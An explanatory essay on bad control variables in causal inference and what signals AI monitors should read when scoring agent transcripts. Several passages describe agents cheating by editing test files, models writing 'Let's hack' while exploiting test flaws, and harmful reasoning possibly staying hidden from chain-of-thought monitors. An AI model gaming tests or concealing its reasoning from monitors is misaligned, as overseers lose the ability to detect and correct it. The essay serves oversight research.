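# Bad controls and the choice of signals for AI monitors

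## Controls, causal graphs and AI monitors

In statistics, a control variable is one that an analyst holds fixed while estimating the effect of one thing on another. Analysts add controls to make a comparison fair, but some, which economists call bad controls, make the estimate worse. The oversight of AI systems involves a choice that looks similar. Developers run programs called monitors, which read the record of an AI system's work and score it for misconduct, and someone must decide what each monitor reads. Whether the economists' warning applies to that decision depends on what controls and monitors are for.

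### What it means to control for something

Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of schooling (the treatment) raises earnings (the outcome). People with more schooling earn more, but they also tend to have better-educated parents, who may help their careers in ways unrelated to school. A raw comparison would count the effect of any such help as part of the effect of schooling. To control for parents' education, the economist groups people by their parents' education, compares the earnings of those with more and less schooling within each group, and averages the differences across groups. Adding parents' education as a term in a regression does roughly the same thing.

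*Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009), reports this comparison for 2,434 American men, using survey data. With no controls, each additional year of schooling was associated with wages about 14 percent higher (a coefficient of 0.132 on the logarithm of wages). Controlling for parents' schooling, age, race and region lowered the figure to about 12 percent, and adding a military aptitude test score lowered it to about 9 percent. The part that disappeared is usually interpreted as a wage difference that schooling did not cause.

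### Three small graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects and no loops. A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it is open if it makes those two variables associated in the data. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) builds its analysis from three patterns.

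A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome:

schooling ← parents' education → earnings

This path is open by default, so schooling and earnings would be correlated even if schools taught nothing that employers pay for. Holding parents' education fixed blocks the path.

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment produces its effect:

schooling → occupation → earnings

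This path is also open by default, and holding occupation fixed blocks it. But that removes part of the effect the study set out to measure, because the total effect of schooling includes the effect of getting people into better-paid occupations. Holding occupation fixed makes sense only if the economist wants the direct effect, the part that does not pass through occupation.

A collider is a variable that two others on the path both cause. Elwert and Winship (2014) illustrate it with film actors:

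talent → success in Hollywood ← beauty

If talent and beauty are unrelated in the population and either one helps an actor succeed, the path between them is closed by default, so people's looks don't predict whether they can act. Looking only at successful actors opens the path. A star who lacks one quality must have succeeded through the other, so talent and beauty are negatively correlated among stars although neither affects the other.

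Longer paths combine these patterns, and a single blocked point blocks the whole path. Controlling for a confounder or mediator on a path blocks that path. A collider blocks the path by itself, unless the analyst controls for the collider or one of its descendants, which are the variables reached by following arrows forward from it. Controlling for a descendant partially controls for the variable it came from. For example, studying only actors with large incomes opens much the same path as studying only actors who succeeded in Hollywood.

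The back-door criterion turns these rules into a test for a proposed set of controls. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The set passes if no variable in it is a descendant of the treatment, and if together the variables block every back-door path between treatment and outcome. When a set Z passes, the analyst can compute the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened:

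E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, Z] ]

The left side is the average outcome Y if someone set the treatment X to x for everybody. To get the right side, the analyst averages Y among people who happen to have X = x at each level of Z, then averages those figures, weighting each level of Z by its share of the whole population.

In the schooling example, parents' education passes the test, but occupation fails because it is a descendant of schooling. These results hold only if the arrows in the graph are correct. If an unrecorded trait such as ambition also raises both schooling and earnings, there is a second back-door path, and controlling for parents' education alone is no longer enough. Cinelli and his co-authors say plainly that an analyst cannot tell good controls from bad without knowing the causal structure.

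### How the bad control got its name

Before the term "bad controls" existed, Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, examined what happens when an analyst adjusts for a variable that the treatment may have changed. He did not rule out such adjustment. He concluded that estimates from observational studies can be biased whether the analyst adjusts only for pre-treatment variables or for later variables as well, though for quite different reasons. He thought that adjusting for a later variable may be advisable in two circumstances. The first is when it is a plausible stand-in for an earlier variable that nobody recorded, as a test score from the second year of high school may be for a score from before high school. The second is when the treated and untreated groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment should have barely affected,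 which in his example was hormone use. In both cases, he wanted the analyst to check how much the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

Rosenbaum's advice left much to judgement. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, offered a procedure. The researcher draws the assumptions as a diagram and uses the diagram to check whether they are sufficient to identify the effect. If they are, the researcher derives from it a formula for the effect in terms of observed data. The back-door criterion comes from this work.

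Labour economists approached the problem differently, by asking what experiment each study was meant to imitate. Angrist and Krueger (1999) already stressed the distinction between variables that have causal effects, control variables and outcomes. Ten years later, Angrist and Pischke's textbook defined bad controls as "variables that are themselves outcome variables in the notional experiment at hand". Their main example is a college degree, which makes it easier to get a white-collar job. Even if degrees were assigned at random, graduates and non-graduates in white-collar jobs would not be comparable, because a person who got such a job without a degree is probably unusual. When Angrist and Pischke added occupation to their wage regression, the schooling coefficient dropped from 0.087 to 0.066, and they thought the drop was hard to interpret.

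Angrist and Pischke concluded that variables measured before the treatment was determined are generally good controls. They relaxed this rule in one case, which is close to Rosenbaum's. A test score from after schooling is a flawed substitute for early ability, but they accept that including it may still be better than not controlling for ability.

Cinelli and colleagues object that the timing rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying good controls. Suppose a researcher asks whether one person's civic engagement spreads to another, and looks only at pairs of friends. The friendship came before the engagement, so the timing rule counts it as a good control. But both people's characters helped cause the friendship, which makes it a collider, so restricting the study to friends links their behaviour even if nothing spread. Conversely, some variables that the treatment affects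 lie on no path that matters, and controlling for them introduces no bias. The objection seems right, and it matters especially for AI monitors, because nearly everything a monitor could read arises after the system starts work. A rule based on timing would exclude almost all of it indiscriminately.

### What monitors and judges can see

A monitor is usually a language model. It reads the record of another system's work, often called a transcript, and scores it for behaviour such as sabotage or cheating on a test. Monitoring matters most for agents, AI systems that run commands, edit files and send messages instead of only answering questions. A high score can lead the operator to block an action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. A judge is a language model that scores another model's output for quality or correctness.

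The operator wants to know whether the system cheated, which is the monitor's target. The record is seldom enough to tell. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may edit one of the tests, and the edit is visible, but an honest agent fixing a faulty test would leave the same trace. The monitor therefore has to use proxy signals, which are observable evidence about the target. There are seven main kinds.

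| Signal | What it holds | Where it stands relative to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions and material that the system received | Before it |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning that the model writes out before it answers or acts | Between the prompt and the action |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the network computes while it processes text | Alongside the chain of thought and the action |
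| Actions | Commands, file edits, messages | The visible part of the behaviour |
| Final output | The answer or code that the system delivers | At the end of it |
| Metadata | Length, running time, the name of the model, the date | Mixed: the model's name comes before, the length after |
| Earlier verdicts | Scores from another monitor, a judge or a human reviewer | After whatever that reviewer saw |

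The last column is a rough inference from how such systems run. The clearest example is a long task, where each action changes what the system reads next, so an early output becomes a cause of later reasoning.

The chain of thought has drawn the most attention of these signals. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious. They compare the reasoning to activations. When developers train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answers, they shape the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to a good answer, so it may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues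 also warn that written reasoning is an incomplete account of the computation behind an answer, and that on tasks a model can do without writing anything down, the text may look harmless while the harmful reasoning stays in the activations.

That second possibility has become more pressing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work: the reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, it must match the computation, the monitor must catch the harm in it, and it must add something to what the actions already show. They report that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging in this respect than earlier models. As chain of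 thought becomes a weaker signal, the choice among the other signals matters more.

### Three meanings of conditioning

Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed in an inference. The term covers three different acts, and it is easy to misapply a rule that suits one of them to another.

An analyst can condition on a variable by adding it to a regression. Suppose a laboratory uses the coefficient on a new training method to estimate whether the method makes its model cheat more often, and someone proposes controlling for the length of the chain of thought. If the method lengthens the reasoning, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find a way to cheat, then length is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the effect from the coefficient. The bad-control warning applies here as it does to schooling and occupation.

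Filtering the data is also a form of conditioning, and it is harder to notice because it adds no term to any equation. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, argue that analysing only the people who join a health study and stay in it can amount to conditioning on a collider. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) had already shown that this problem has the same causal structure as the problem of adjusting for variables that an earlier exposure affected. A researcher who studies only the transcripts that an earlier monitor flagged has the same problem as the student of film stars. If clumsy formatting and real cheating each make a flag more likely, then the clumsily formatted transcripts among those flagged will tend to be the ones without cheating, even if formatting and cheating are unrelated in the full set.

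The remaining sense is giving a variable to a monitor as an input, which has a different purpose. A regression coefficient describes a comparison over many cases, in the simplest form E[Y | X = 1, Z] − E[Y | X = 0, Z], and the analyst hopes to read it as the effect of X. A monitor estimates P(target | signals) for a single transcript, and nobody needs to read that probability as an effect. A path that would bias the coefficient can therefore make the probability more accurate. For example, looks are negatively associated with acting talent among stars, although they have no effect on it. The association would mislead a researcher who read it as causal, but it helps someone guess whether a particular star can act.

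Applying the rule for regressions to a monitor's inputs would mean hiding the reasoning, the actions and the output, since the system's training affects all of them. The monitor would then have to judge conduct from little more than the prompt. Conversely, an analyst who has seen a signal make a monitor's scores more accurate may add it to a regression that compares two models, and so remove part of the difference that the comparison was meant to find. There may still be good reasons to withhold a signal from a monitor, because a real monitor can give a signal too much weight, and a signal can lose its value once a developer trains a system against the score.

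## How a control variable can distort an estimate

A control variable can hide part of a treatment's effect. It can also make a helpful treatment look harmful, even in a randomised experiment with unlimited data. Angrist and Pischke's example of college, occupation and wages is the simplest illustration of how this happens.

### College, occupation and wages

Suppose a lottery decides who goes to college. Each person has two potential wages, Y1 with a degree and Y0 without one, but earns only one of them. Each person also has two potential occupations. W1 equals 1 if the person would do white-collar work with a degree, and W0 equals 1 if the person would do it without one. Because the lottery makes graduates and non-graduates alike on average, the difference in average wages between all graduates and all non-graduates gives the average of Y1 − Y0, which is the average effect of college on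 wages.

An analyst who looks only at white-collar workers gets something else. The graduates in those jobs are people with W1 = 1, and the non-graduates in them are people with W0 = 1. The difference in their average wages is

E[Y1 | W1 = 1] − E[Y0 | W0 = 1]

Subtracting and adding E[Y0 | W1 = 1] splits this into two parts:

E[Y1 − Y0 | W1 = 1] + ( E[Y0 | W1 = 1] − E[Y0 | W0 = 1] )

The part before the plus sign is the effect of college on people who would do white-collar work if they had a degree. The part in brackets, the selection term, is the difference between what two different groups of people would earn without a degree, so college does not cause that difference.

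A hypothetical example shows how large the selection term can be. The population has three groups of equal size, and college adds 2 to everyone's wage.

| Group | Job without college | Job with college | Wage without college | Wage with college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always white-collar | White-collar | White-collar | 30 | 32 |
| White-collar only with college | Blue-collar | White-collar | 20 | 22 |
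| Never white-collar | Blue-collar | Blue-collar | 10 | 12 |

White-collar graduates come from the top two groups and average 27. White-collar non-graduates all come from the top group and earn 30. The difference is −3, although college raises every wage by 2. Without college, the white-collar graduates would average 25, so the selection term is 25 − 30 = −5, and 2 − 5 = −3. The difference among blue-collar workers is also −3, because graduates earn 12 and non-graduates average 15. A regression that controls for occupation would also give −3.

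In this population a person's job has no effect on pay, so the part of the effect that does not run through occupation is the full 2, not −3. In *Making Regression Make Sense*, Angrist and Pischke also reject reading such an estimate as the direct effect. The selection term could in principle have either sign, but they think it is probably negative in real life too, because white-collar workers without degrees are likely to be unusually able.

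### The same distortion in a linear model

Occupation is a collider in the causal graph. College affects it, and so do personal qualities that also affect wages. If the effects in the graph are linear, there is an exact formula for the bias.

Let T be the treatment and U an unrecorded cause of the outcome. They are independent, and each has variance 1. The proposed control C and the outcome Y are

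C = T + U + e, where the noise e has variance s

Y = bT + gU + noise

For example, T could be the amount of a certain kind of training a model received, U the difficulty of its task, C the number of steps it took and Y how much it cheated. A regression of Y on T alone recovers the true effect b, because U is unrelated to T.

Now add C to the regression. Subtracting T from C leaves U + e, which is a noisy reading of U. The best linear guess of U from that reading is (C − T)/(1 + s), because U supplies 1 part in 1 + s of its variance. Putting the guess in place of U in the equation for Y gives

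bT + g(C − T)/(1 + s) = [b − g/(1 + s)]T + [g/(1 + s)]C

Controlling for C changes the coefficient on T from b to b − g/(1 + s). Among cases with the same C, those with a high T tend to have a low U, so the coefficient on T also includes the effect of the low U. If b is 1 and g is 2, the coefficient becomes 0.8 when s is 9, zero when s is 1, and −1 when s is 0.

Measuring C more precisely makes the estimate worse, contrary to what analysts usually expect. The bias is largest when s is zero, that is, when the analyst measures C perfectly and nothing else affects it. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate approaches b − g/(1 + s) as the sample grows, and more data only narrows the margin of error around that biased value. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to the source lists that AI search engines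 display, which depend both on the sources behind an answer and on features of the answer itself. The result probably also matters for comparisons of AI agents, because logs record step counts and running times almost exactly, leaving little measurement noise to reduce the bias.

### Helpful, harmful and harmless controls

Controlling for a variable that isn't a collider can also distort an estimate. The table gives the main cases that Cinelli and colleagues work through. T is the treatment, Y the outcome, C the proposed control and M a mediator. U, U1 and U2 are unrecorded variables. In every row, T may also affect Y directly.

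| Role of C | Path | What controlling for C does to the estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | T ← C → Y | Removes bias |
| Cause of the outcome only | C → Y | Adds no bias and usually improves precision |
| Cause of the treatment only, with a hidden confounder | C → T ← U → Y | Enlarges the existing bias |
| Collider from before the treatment | T ← U1 → C ← U2 → Y | Adds bias |
| Mediator | T → C → Y | Removes the part that runs through C |
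| Descendant of a mediator | T → M → Y, with M → C | Removes some of the part that runs through M |
| Effect of the treatment and of a hidden cause of the outcome | T → C ← U → Y | Adds bias |
| Effect of the outcome | T → Y → C | Shrinks the effect |
| Effect of the treatment with no other link to the outcome | T → C | Adds no bias but costs precision |

Mediators cause trouble mainly when an analyst confuses a treatment's total effect with its direct effect. Vanhove (2021), in *The consequences of controlling for a post-treatment variable*, simulated a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 directly and by another 0.75 through a mediator. Over 5,000 simulated datasets, the estimate averaged 1.75 without the mediator in the regression and 1.00 with it. Both estimates are correct, the first for the total effect and the second for the direct effect. The same choice between effects arises when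 someone adjusts a comparison of models for the length of their answers.

Controlling for a descendant of a mediator biases the estimate less than controlling for the mediator itself. Under the linear formula that Cinelli and his co-authors derive, controlling for the descendant removes a third of the total effect from the estimate if the treatment explains half the variance of the mediator and the mediator explains half the variance of the descendant.

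Controlling for a mediator can mislead even an analyst who wants the direct effect, because a mediator is also a collider if some hidden variable affects both it and the outcome. This may explain an epidemiological puzzle that Cinelli and colleagues recount. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. If a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be some other cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only small babies would then make smoking look protective.

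Controlling for a variable C that the outcome affects can also distort the estimate, though this is less intuitive because C comes after both the treatment and the outcome. People with similar values of C tend to have similar outcomes, so comparing them shrinks the difference between treated and untreated people. In Vanhove's simulation of this case, the true effect was 1, but the average estimate fell to 0.31 after controlling for C. The spread of the estimates also fell, from 0.14 to 0.09, so the wrong analysis looked more precise. When the treatment also affected C directly, the average estimate was −0.38.

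The one exception is when the treatment has no effect on the outcome and no separate effect on C. Controlling for C then does not create an association, so the analyst can still test whether the effect is zero.

Choosing a sample can distort an estimate in the same way as adding a control. Nineteenth-century records suggest that British and American men were getting shorter while their economies improved, but many of those records describe soldiers. Taller men may have had better civilian prospects and so enlisted less often. If so, a historian who uses army records is conditioning on enlistment, which depends partly on height. Similarly, an operator who studies only flagged transcripts is conditioning on the flag, which depends partly on the behaviour.

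Bias amplification can occur when a study controls for a variable from before the treatment. Suppose ambition raises both schooling and earnings but nobody has recorded it, while the distance from home to the nearest college affects schooling and has no other link to earnings. Controlling for distance removes variation in schooling that had nothing to do with ambition, so ambition accounts for a larger share of what remains. In a linear model, the bias from ambition grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between distance and schooling. If distance explained half the variance in schooling, the bias would double. Distance can still be useful as an instrument, a source of outside variation in the treatment, but that requires a different formula.

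The last row of the table shows why "never use anything measured afterwards" is too crude a rule. In Vanhove's simulation of this case, including the variable left the average estimate at 1.00 and raised its spread from 0.14 to 0.18. A variable measured afterwards may also be unaffected by the treatment, in which case it works like a variable from before. If it strongly predicts the outcome, including it makes the estimate more precise.

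A post-treatment variable can even repair an estimate. Imagine a drug trial in which side effects lead some patients to drop out, and poor general health leads others to drop out:

drug → side effects → staying in the trial ← general health → recovery

The researchers have data only on patients who stayed, so they have already conditioned on a collider. If the side effects do not themselves affect recovery, controlling for them blocks the path that the dropouts opened. In a linear model, this recovers the full effect of the drug. To rely on any of these exceptions, though, an analyst has to justify the arrows missing from the graph as well as those in it.

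### When including and omitting a variable both bias the estimate

Angrist and Pischke's exception to their timing rule, the test score from after schooling, is an example. They call it proxy control. The economist wants to hold early ability fixed, but schooling has itself raised the score. Leaving out constant terms, suppose

log wage = b × schooling + g × early ability + noise

late score = p × schooling + q × early ability

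Solving the second equation for early ability and substituting it into the first gives a coefficient on schooling of b − gp/q. That coefficient is too low if schooling and ability each raise both the score and the wage. Omitting the score gives a coefficient of b + gd, where d is the difference in early ability that goes with one more year of schooling. If abler people stay in school longer, that estimate is too high.

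Suppose a year of schooling raises log wages by 0.08, with g = 0.10, p = 0.2, q = 1 and d = 0.3. The economist estimates 0.11 without the score and 0.06 with it. Angrist and Pischke note that under these assumptions the true effect lies between the two estimates, so running both regressions bounds it. By contrast, they see no good reason to control for occupation.

The bracket depends on Angrist and Pischke's simplifying assumption that the late score is an exact function of schooling and ability, though they acknowledge that real scores contain some randomness. This noise weakens the adjustment and moves the controlled estimate towards the uncontrolled one. If half of the score's variance among people with equal schooling is noise, the controlled estimate in this example is 0.085, and both regressions overstate the effect.

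### The dispute over M-bias

A collider can come before the treatment, as friendship did in the study of civic engagement. Statisticians call the resulting error M-bias, because the graph looks like the letter M with U1 and U2 at the top:

T ← U1 → C ← U2 → Y

In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to Donald Rubin, a leading advocate of the potential-outcomes approach, to ask whether adjusting for observed covariates could ever make an estimate worse. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009) gives a hostile account of the exchange. Rubin held that, on Bayesian principles, an analyst should condition on everything observed, and that leaving out a covariate was "nonscientific ad hockery". He also thought M-bias was rare because it requires a delicate balance of influences. The case for his position is stronger than Pearl allows. An observational study is only as good as the assumption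 that treated and untreated people are comparable after adjusting for what is known about them, and each further covariate usually makes that assumption easier to believe.

Pearl answered that M-bias follows from the structure of the graph and needs no delicate balance. He took his example from Rubin's work on US tobacco litigation, which listed seat-belt use as the first covariate. Wearing a seat belt has no effect on smoking or lung disease, but it reflects attitudes to social norms and health, some of which may affect smoking and others susceptibility to disease. Comparing people with the same seat-belt habits makes those attitudes correlated, which can create a spurious correlation between smoking and lung disease. Pearl limited the warning to causal estimates, and held that someone who only wants to predict whether a person smokes should use the seat-belt data.

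Simulation studies had already suggested that M-bias is small in many realistic settings. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out formulas for its size. In a linear model where the treatment has no effect, let a and b be the correlations of U1 with T and C, and let c and d be those of U2 with C and Y. Adjusting for C produces an estimate of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The bias is small because it comes from multiplying four correlations together. It is −0.0016 if all four are 0.2 and about −0.008 if all four are 0.3.

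Ding and Miratrix also doubted that U1 and U2 would be independent, since both are often traits of the same person. If their correlation is ρ, leaving C out gives a bias of adρ. With all five correlations at 0.2, this bias is 0.008, and adjusting for C lowers it to about 0.006. They concluded that adjusting is generally the better choice, although the bias becomes large when the correlations are very strong.

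Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their algebra but not their conclusion. He calculated that M-bias is 21 to 33 percent as large as the confounding an analyst hopes to remove when the relevant correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and 94 to 137 percent as large when they are 0.6 to 0.7. These figures look too high, since the formula in his comment gives about 20 to 30 percent and 69 to 92 percent. Even so, the two biases are similar in size when correlations are strong.

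Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix had concentrated on positive correlations, where M-bias and confounding partly cancel. When the product bcρ is negative, they reinforce each other, and adjusting can make the estimate worse. In the example above, changing ρ to −0.2 leaves the size of the unadjusted bias at 0.008 but raises that of the adjusted bias to 0.009. Pearl held that this happens at all values of the correlations, but Ding and Miratrix's formula allows exceptions, for instance when U1 and U2 are strongly correlated and one of them barely affects C. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examined a wider range of values and reached conclusions between the two positions. He found combinations for which adjusting and not adjusting were equally biased, but also confirmed some of Ding and Miratrix's results.

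The choice is harder when C is a collider that also affects the outcome. Omitting C leaves a back-door path open through U1 and C, while including it opens the path between U1 and U2. Cinelli and colleagues say that it is impossible to tell from the graph alone which error is larger. They suggest setting plausible limits on the strength of the hidden influences and checking how much the estimate changes within those limits.

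Pearl seems right that no blanket rule for adjusting is safe, and Ding and Miratrix seem right that the resulting error is often small when every link is weak. Their conclusion depends partly on nearly deterministic relationships being rare in social science. It probably applies less well to AI systems, where one program's output is often another's input and many recorded variables are close to exact functions of others.

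### Post-treatment controls in published experiments

Researchers who run randomised experiments have the least need for controls, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable, but many add them anyway. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres reviewed the 75 experimental articles that three leading political science journals published between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them (47 percent), the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped cases because of one, and 8 did both. These practices risk bias, but their use does not establish that the results were wrong. In nine articles, however, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had changed a variable they conditioned on.

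To test how much this can distort an estimate, Montgomery and his co-authors ran an experiment with about 1,200 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants leaned Democratic, and the endorsement lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

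They then imagined a reviewer asking whether perceived ideology explained the result, and controlled for how far each participant thought Eid's views were from their own. The estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Splitting the sample by this perceived distance distorted the estimate further, with an apparent effect of +0.257 among people who felt close to Eid and −0.460 among those who felt distant, both highly significant.

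The endorsement changed who felt close to Eid. It raised respondents' average rating of her ideology from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. As a result, the people who felt close to her had an average ideology of 4.6 on the same scale in the endorsement group, but only 3.7 in the other group. The comparison was therefore between more conservative people and more liberal ones, even though the researchers had recorded everyone's ideology before the treatment.

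Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which citizens could help or hinder an authority that punished people for not contributing to a common fund. The original analysis excluded some cases based on the authority's behaviour, and it controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds. One main finding still held without these steps. When citizens could see everything, paying the authority out of the penalties it collected changed how they treated it. Another main finding depended on the exclusions and controls. The effect of hiding information from citizens when the authority earned a fixed salary was −0.575 and statistically insignificant in the full data, but −0.719 and significant once those steps were applied.

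Montgomery and colleagues advise experimenters never to condition on post-treatment variables, and to ask background questions and check participants' attention before the treatment begins. They add that a statistical test cannot establish that a variable is safe to condition on, because failing to detect a difference between the groups does not prove that the treatment had no effect on the variable. Their rule is stricter than the graphs require, but it is sensible in a randomised experiment, where the plain comparison is already unbiased and following the rule sacrifices at most some precision. The same reasoning applies to a developer who assigns training methods at random.

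### Letting an algorithm choose the controls

Analysts of observational data have no such safe default, and they often have hundreds of candidate controls. One popular response is double machine learning. *Double Machine Learning and Bad Controls* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) examines a version in which an algorithm selects the variables that best predict the outcome, then those that best predict the treatment, and a regression controls for all of them. This works well if every candidate is harmless. But effects of the treatment, and colliders related to it, can predict the treatment very well, so the algorithm tends to select them.

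Hünermund and his co-authors simulated datasets with 100 observations, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. With ten M-bias colliders among the candidates, the estimate was too low by 0.13 on average. With ten mediators that shared hidden causes with the outcome, it differed from the direct effect by 0.54. With only one bad control among the hundred, the errors were 0.05 and 0.14 respectively. In the M-bias case, a simpler method that selected only predictors of the outcome did slightly better because it selected fewer of the colliders.

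Hünermund and colleagues also tried the method on American wage data from six years between 1981 and 2011. Blau and Kahn, who had used the data to estimate the pay gap between men and women, deliberately left out marital status because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues included it among the possible controls, the algorithm selected it in all six years, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6 percent larger than in an ordinary regression without it. Nobody knows the true gap, so calling the larger estimate biased depends on assuming that marriage is a mediator with hidden links to wages. The simulations are stronger evidence because the right answer is known in them.

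Hünermund and colleagues conclude that each control needs its own causal justification, and that a few well-justified controls may be better than a large set searched by an algorithm. This advice seems at least as relevant to an analyst studying what made an AI agent cheat. An agent's logs can contain hundreds of candidate variables, most of them recorded after the treatment, and an algorithm that picks the best predictors does not identify which ones the treatment changed.

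## Deciding whether the score should predict or explain

A monitor's designer has to decide whether its score should predict misbehaviour in a single transcript or help measure what causes misbehaviour. The bad-control rule applies only to the second purpose, and the two purposes call for different variables. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the difference through every stage of statistical work. An analyst testing a causal theory chooses variables by their role in that theory. A forecaster can ignore causal roles and choose variables by their association with the outcome, the quality of their data, and whether they will be available in time. For example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality, but a forecaster can't use it while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a monitor that must approve a command before it runs can't use the command's result.

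Missing values are a nuisance in a causal study, but they can help with prediction. Shmueli notes that gaps in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud. Gaps in an agent's log might be informative for the same reason.

### An edited test file

Imagine 10,000 transcripts of a coding agent whose task is to make a program pass its tests. In 5 percent of them the agent misbehaves (M), meaning that it sets out to cheat. In 20 percent the test environment is broken (B), for instance because a test contains a mistake. M and B are independent, and each can lead the agent to edit a test file (E):

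M → E ← B

| Situation | Transcripts | Chance of an edit | Transcripts with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,600 | 0.02 | 152 |
| Misbehaviour only | 400 | 0.80 | 320 |
| Broken environment only | 1,900 | 0.50 | 950 |
| Both | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |

There are 1,512 transcripts with an edit, and the agent misbehaved in 410 of them, so P(M | E) = 0.27. Seeing the edit raises the probability of misbehaviour from 5 percent to 27 percent. Checking the environment sharpens the verdict:

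P(M | E, B) = 90 / 1,040 = 0.09

P(M | E, not B) = 320 / 472 = 0.68

This is an example of explaining away. A broken environment gives an innocent reason for the edit, which makes a guilty reason less likely. A working environment mostly rules out that innocent reason.

E, the edit, is a collider. A monitor that ignored it for that reason would have to give every transcript the same 5 percent probability of misbehaviour, because B, the state of the environment, has no bearing on misbehaviour on its own. B is useful only because E is a collider. When a transcript contains an edit, knowing B changes the probability of misbehaviour by 59 percentage points.

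An analyst who wants the effect of broken environments on misbehaviour has to leave E out of the controls. The agent misbehaves in 5 percent of transcripts whether or not the environment is broken, so the effect is zero. But among edited files, the analyst would see misbehaviour in 9 percent of the broken environments and 68 percent of the working ones, and might conclude that broken environments prevent misbehaviour. Applying the back-door adjustment formula to all 10,000 transcripts with E as the control gives a reduction of 9 percentage points, which is impossible when the rate is only 5 percent. Controlling for E could also hide a real harm. If broken environments doubled the rate of misbehaviour to 10 percent, the rate among edited files in broken environments would rise only to 17 percent, still far below the 68 percent in working ones.

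Researchers have made this mistake with real data. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* reports that some once doubted that smoking in pregnancy was harmful because smokers' small babies had a low death rate. Explaining away may account for that low rate. The article suggests that collider bias may also explain why obese patients with diabetes appear to live longer than thinner ones.

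Language models seem able to explain away, at least on simple problems. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models short stories in which two independent causes could produce one effect, and compared their answers with those of 48 undergraduates. They measured how far the probability of one cause fell when the other was known to be present. In the test-file example, that fall is 0.68 − 0.09 = 0.59. It was only about 0.1 in the students' answers and much larger in most models' answers. Adding irrelevant text to the problem weakened the effect in many models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. The stories gave no base rates, so a larger fall was not necessarily more accurate. They also stated the causal links outright, whereas a monitor reading a long transcript has to notice the broken test and realise that it offers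 a rival explanation.

### Why more information cannot hurt an ideal monitor

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good answered him with a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out that proof and identifies a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

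Suppose an operator must choose an act j, such as passing a transcript or sending it for review, without knowing which hypothesis Hi is true. The operator can first look at a signal, at no cost, and the signal has several possible readings Ek. Let uij be the utility of act j if Hi is true, and define

f(j, k) = Σi P(Hi) P(Ek | Hi) uij

The term f(j, k) is the amount that reading k contributes to expected utility if the operator responds with act j. An operator who doesn't look at the reading must choose one act for all readings and can expect at most maxj Σk f(j, k). An operator who looks can choose the best act for each reading and expects Σk maxj f(j, k). The second amount can't be smaller than the first, because an operator who looks can still choose the same act every time.

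Suppose that reviewing a transcript counts as a loss of 1 and missing a case of misbehaviour as a loss of 5. An operator who knows only that the agent edited a test file should review all 1,512 such transcripts, for a total loss of 1,512, because passing one without review has an expected loss of 0.27 × 5, or about 1.36. An operator who also knows whether the environment was broken should pass the 1,040 transcripts where it was and review the other 472. The total loss falls to 922, of which 450 comes from the 90 missed cases. If a missed case counts as a loss of 20, however, even the transcripts with broken environments are worth reviewing. Knowing about the environment then changes no decision, so it neither reduces nor increases the total loss.

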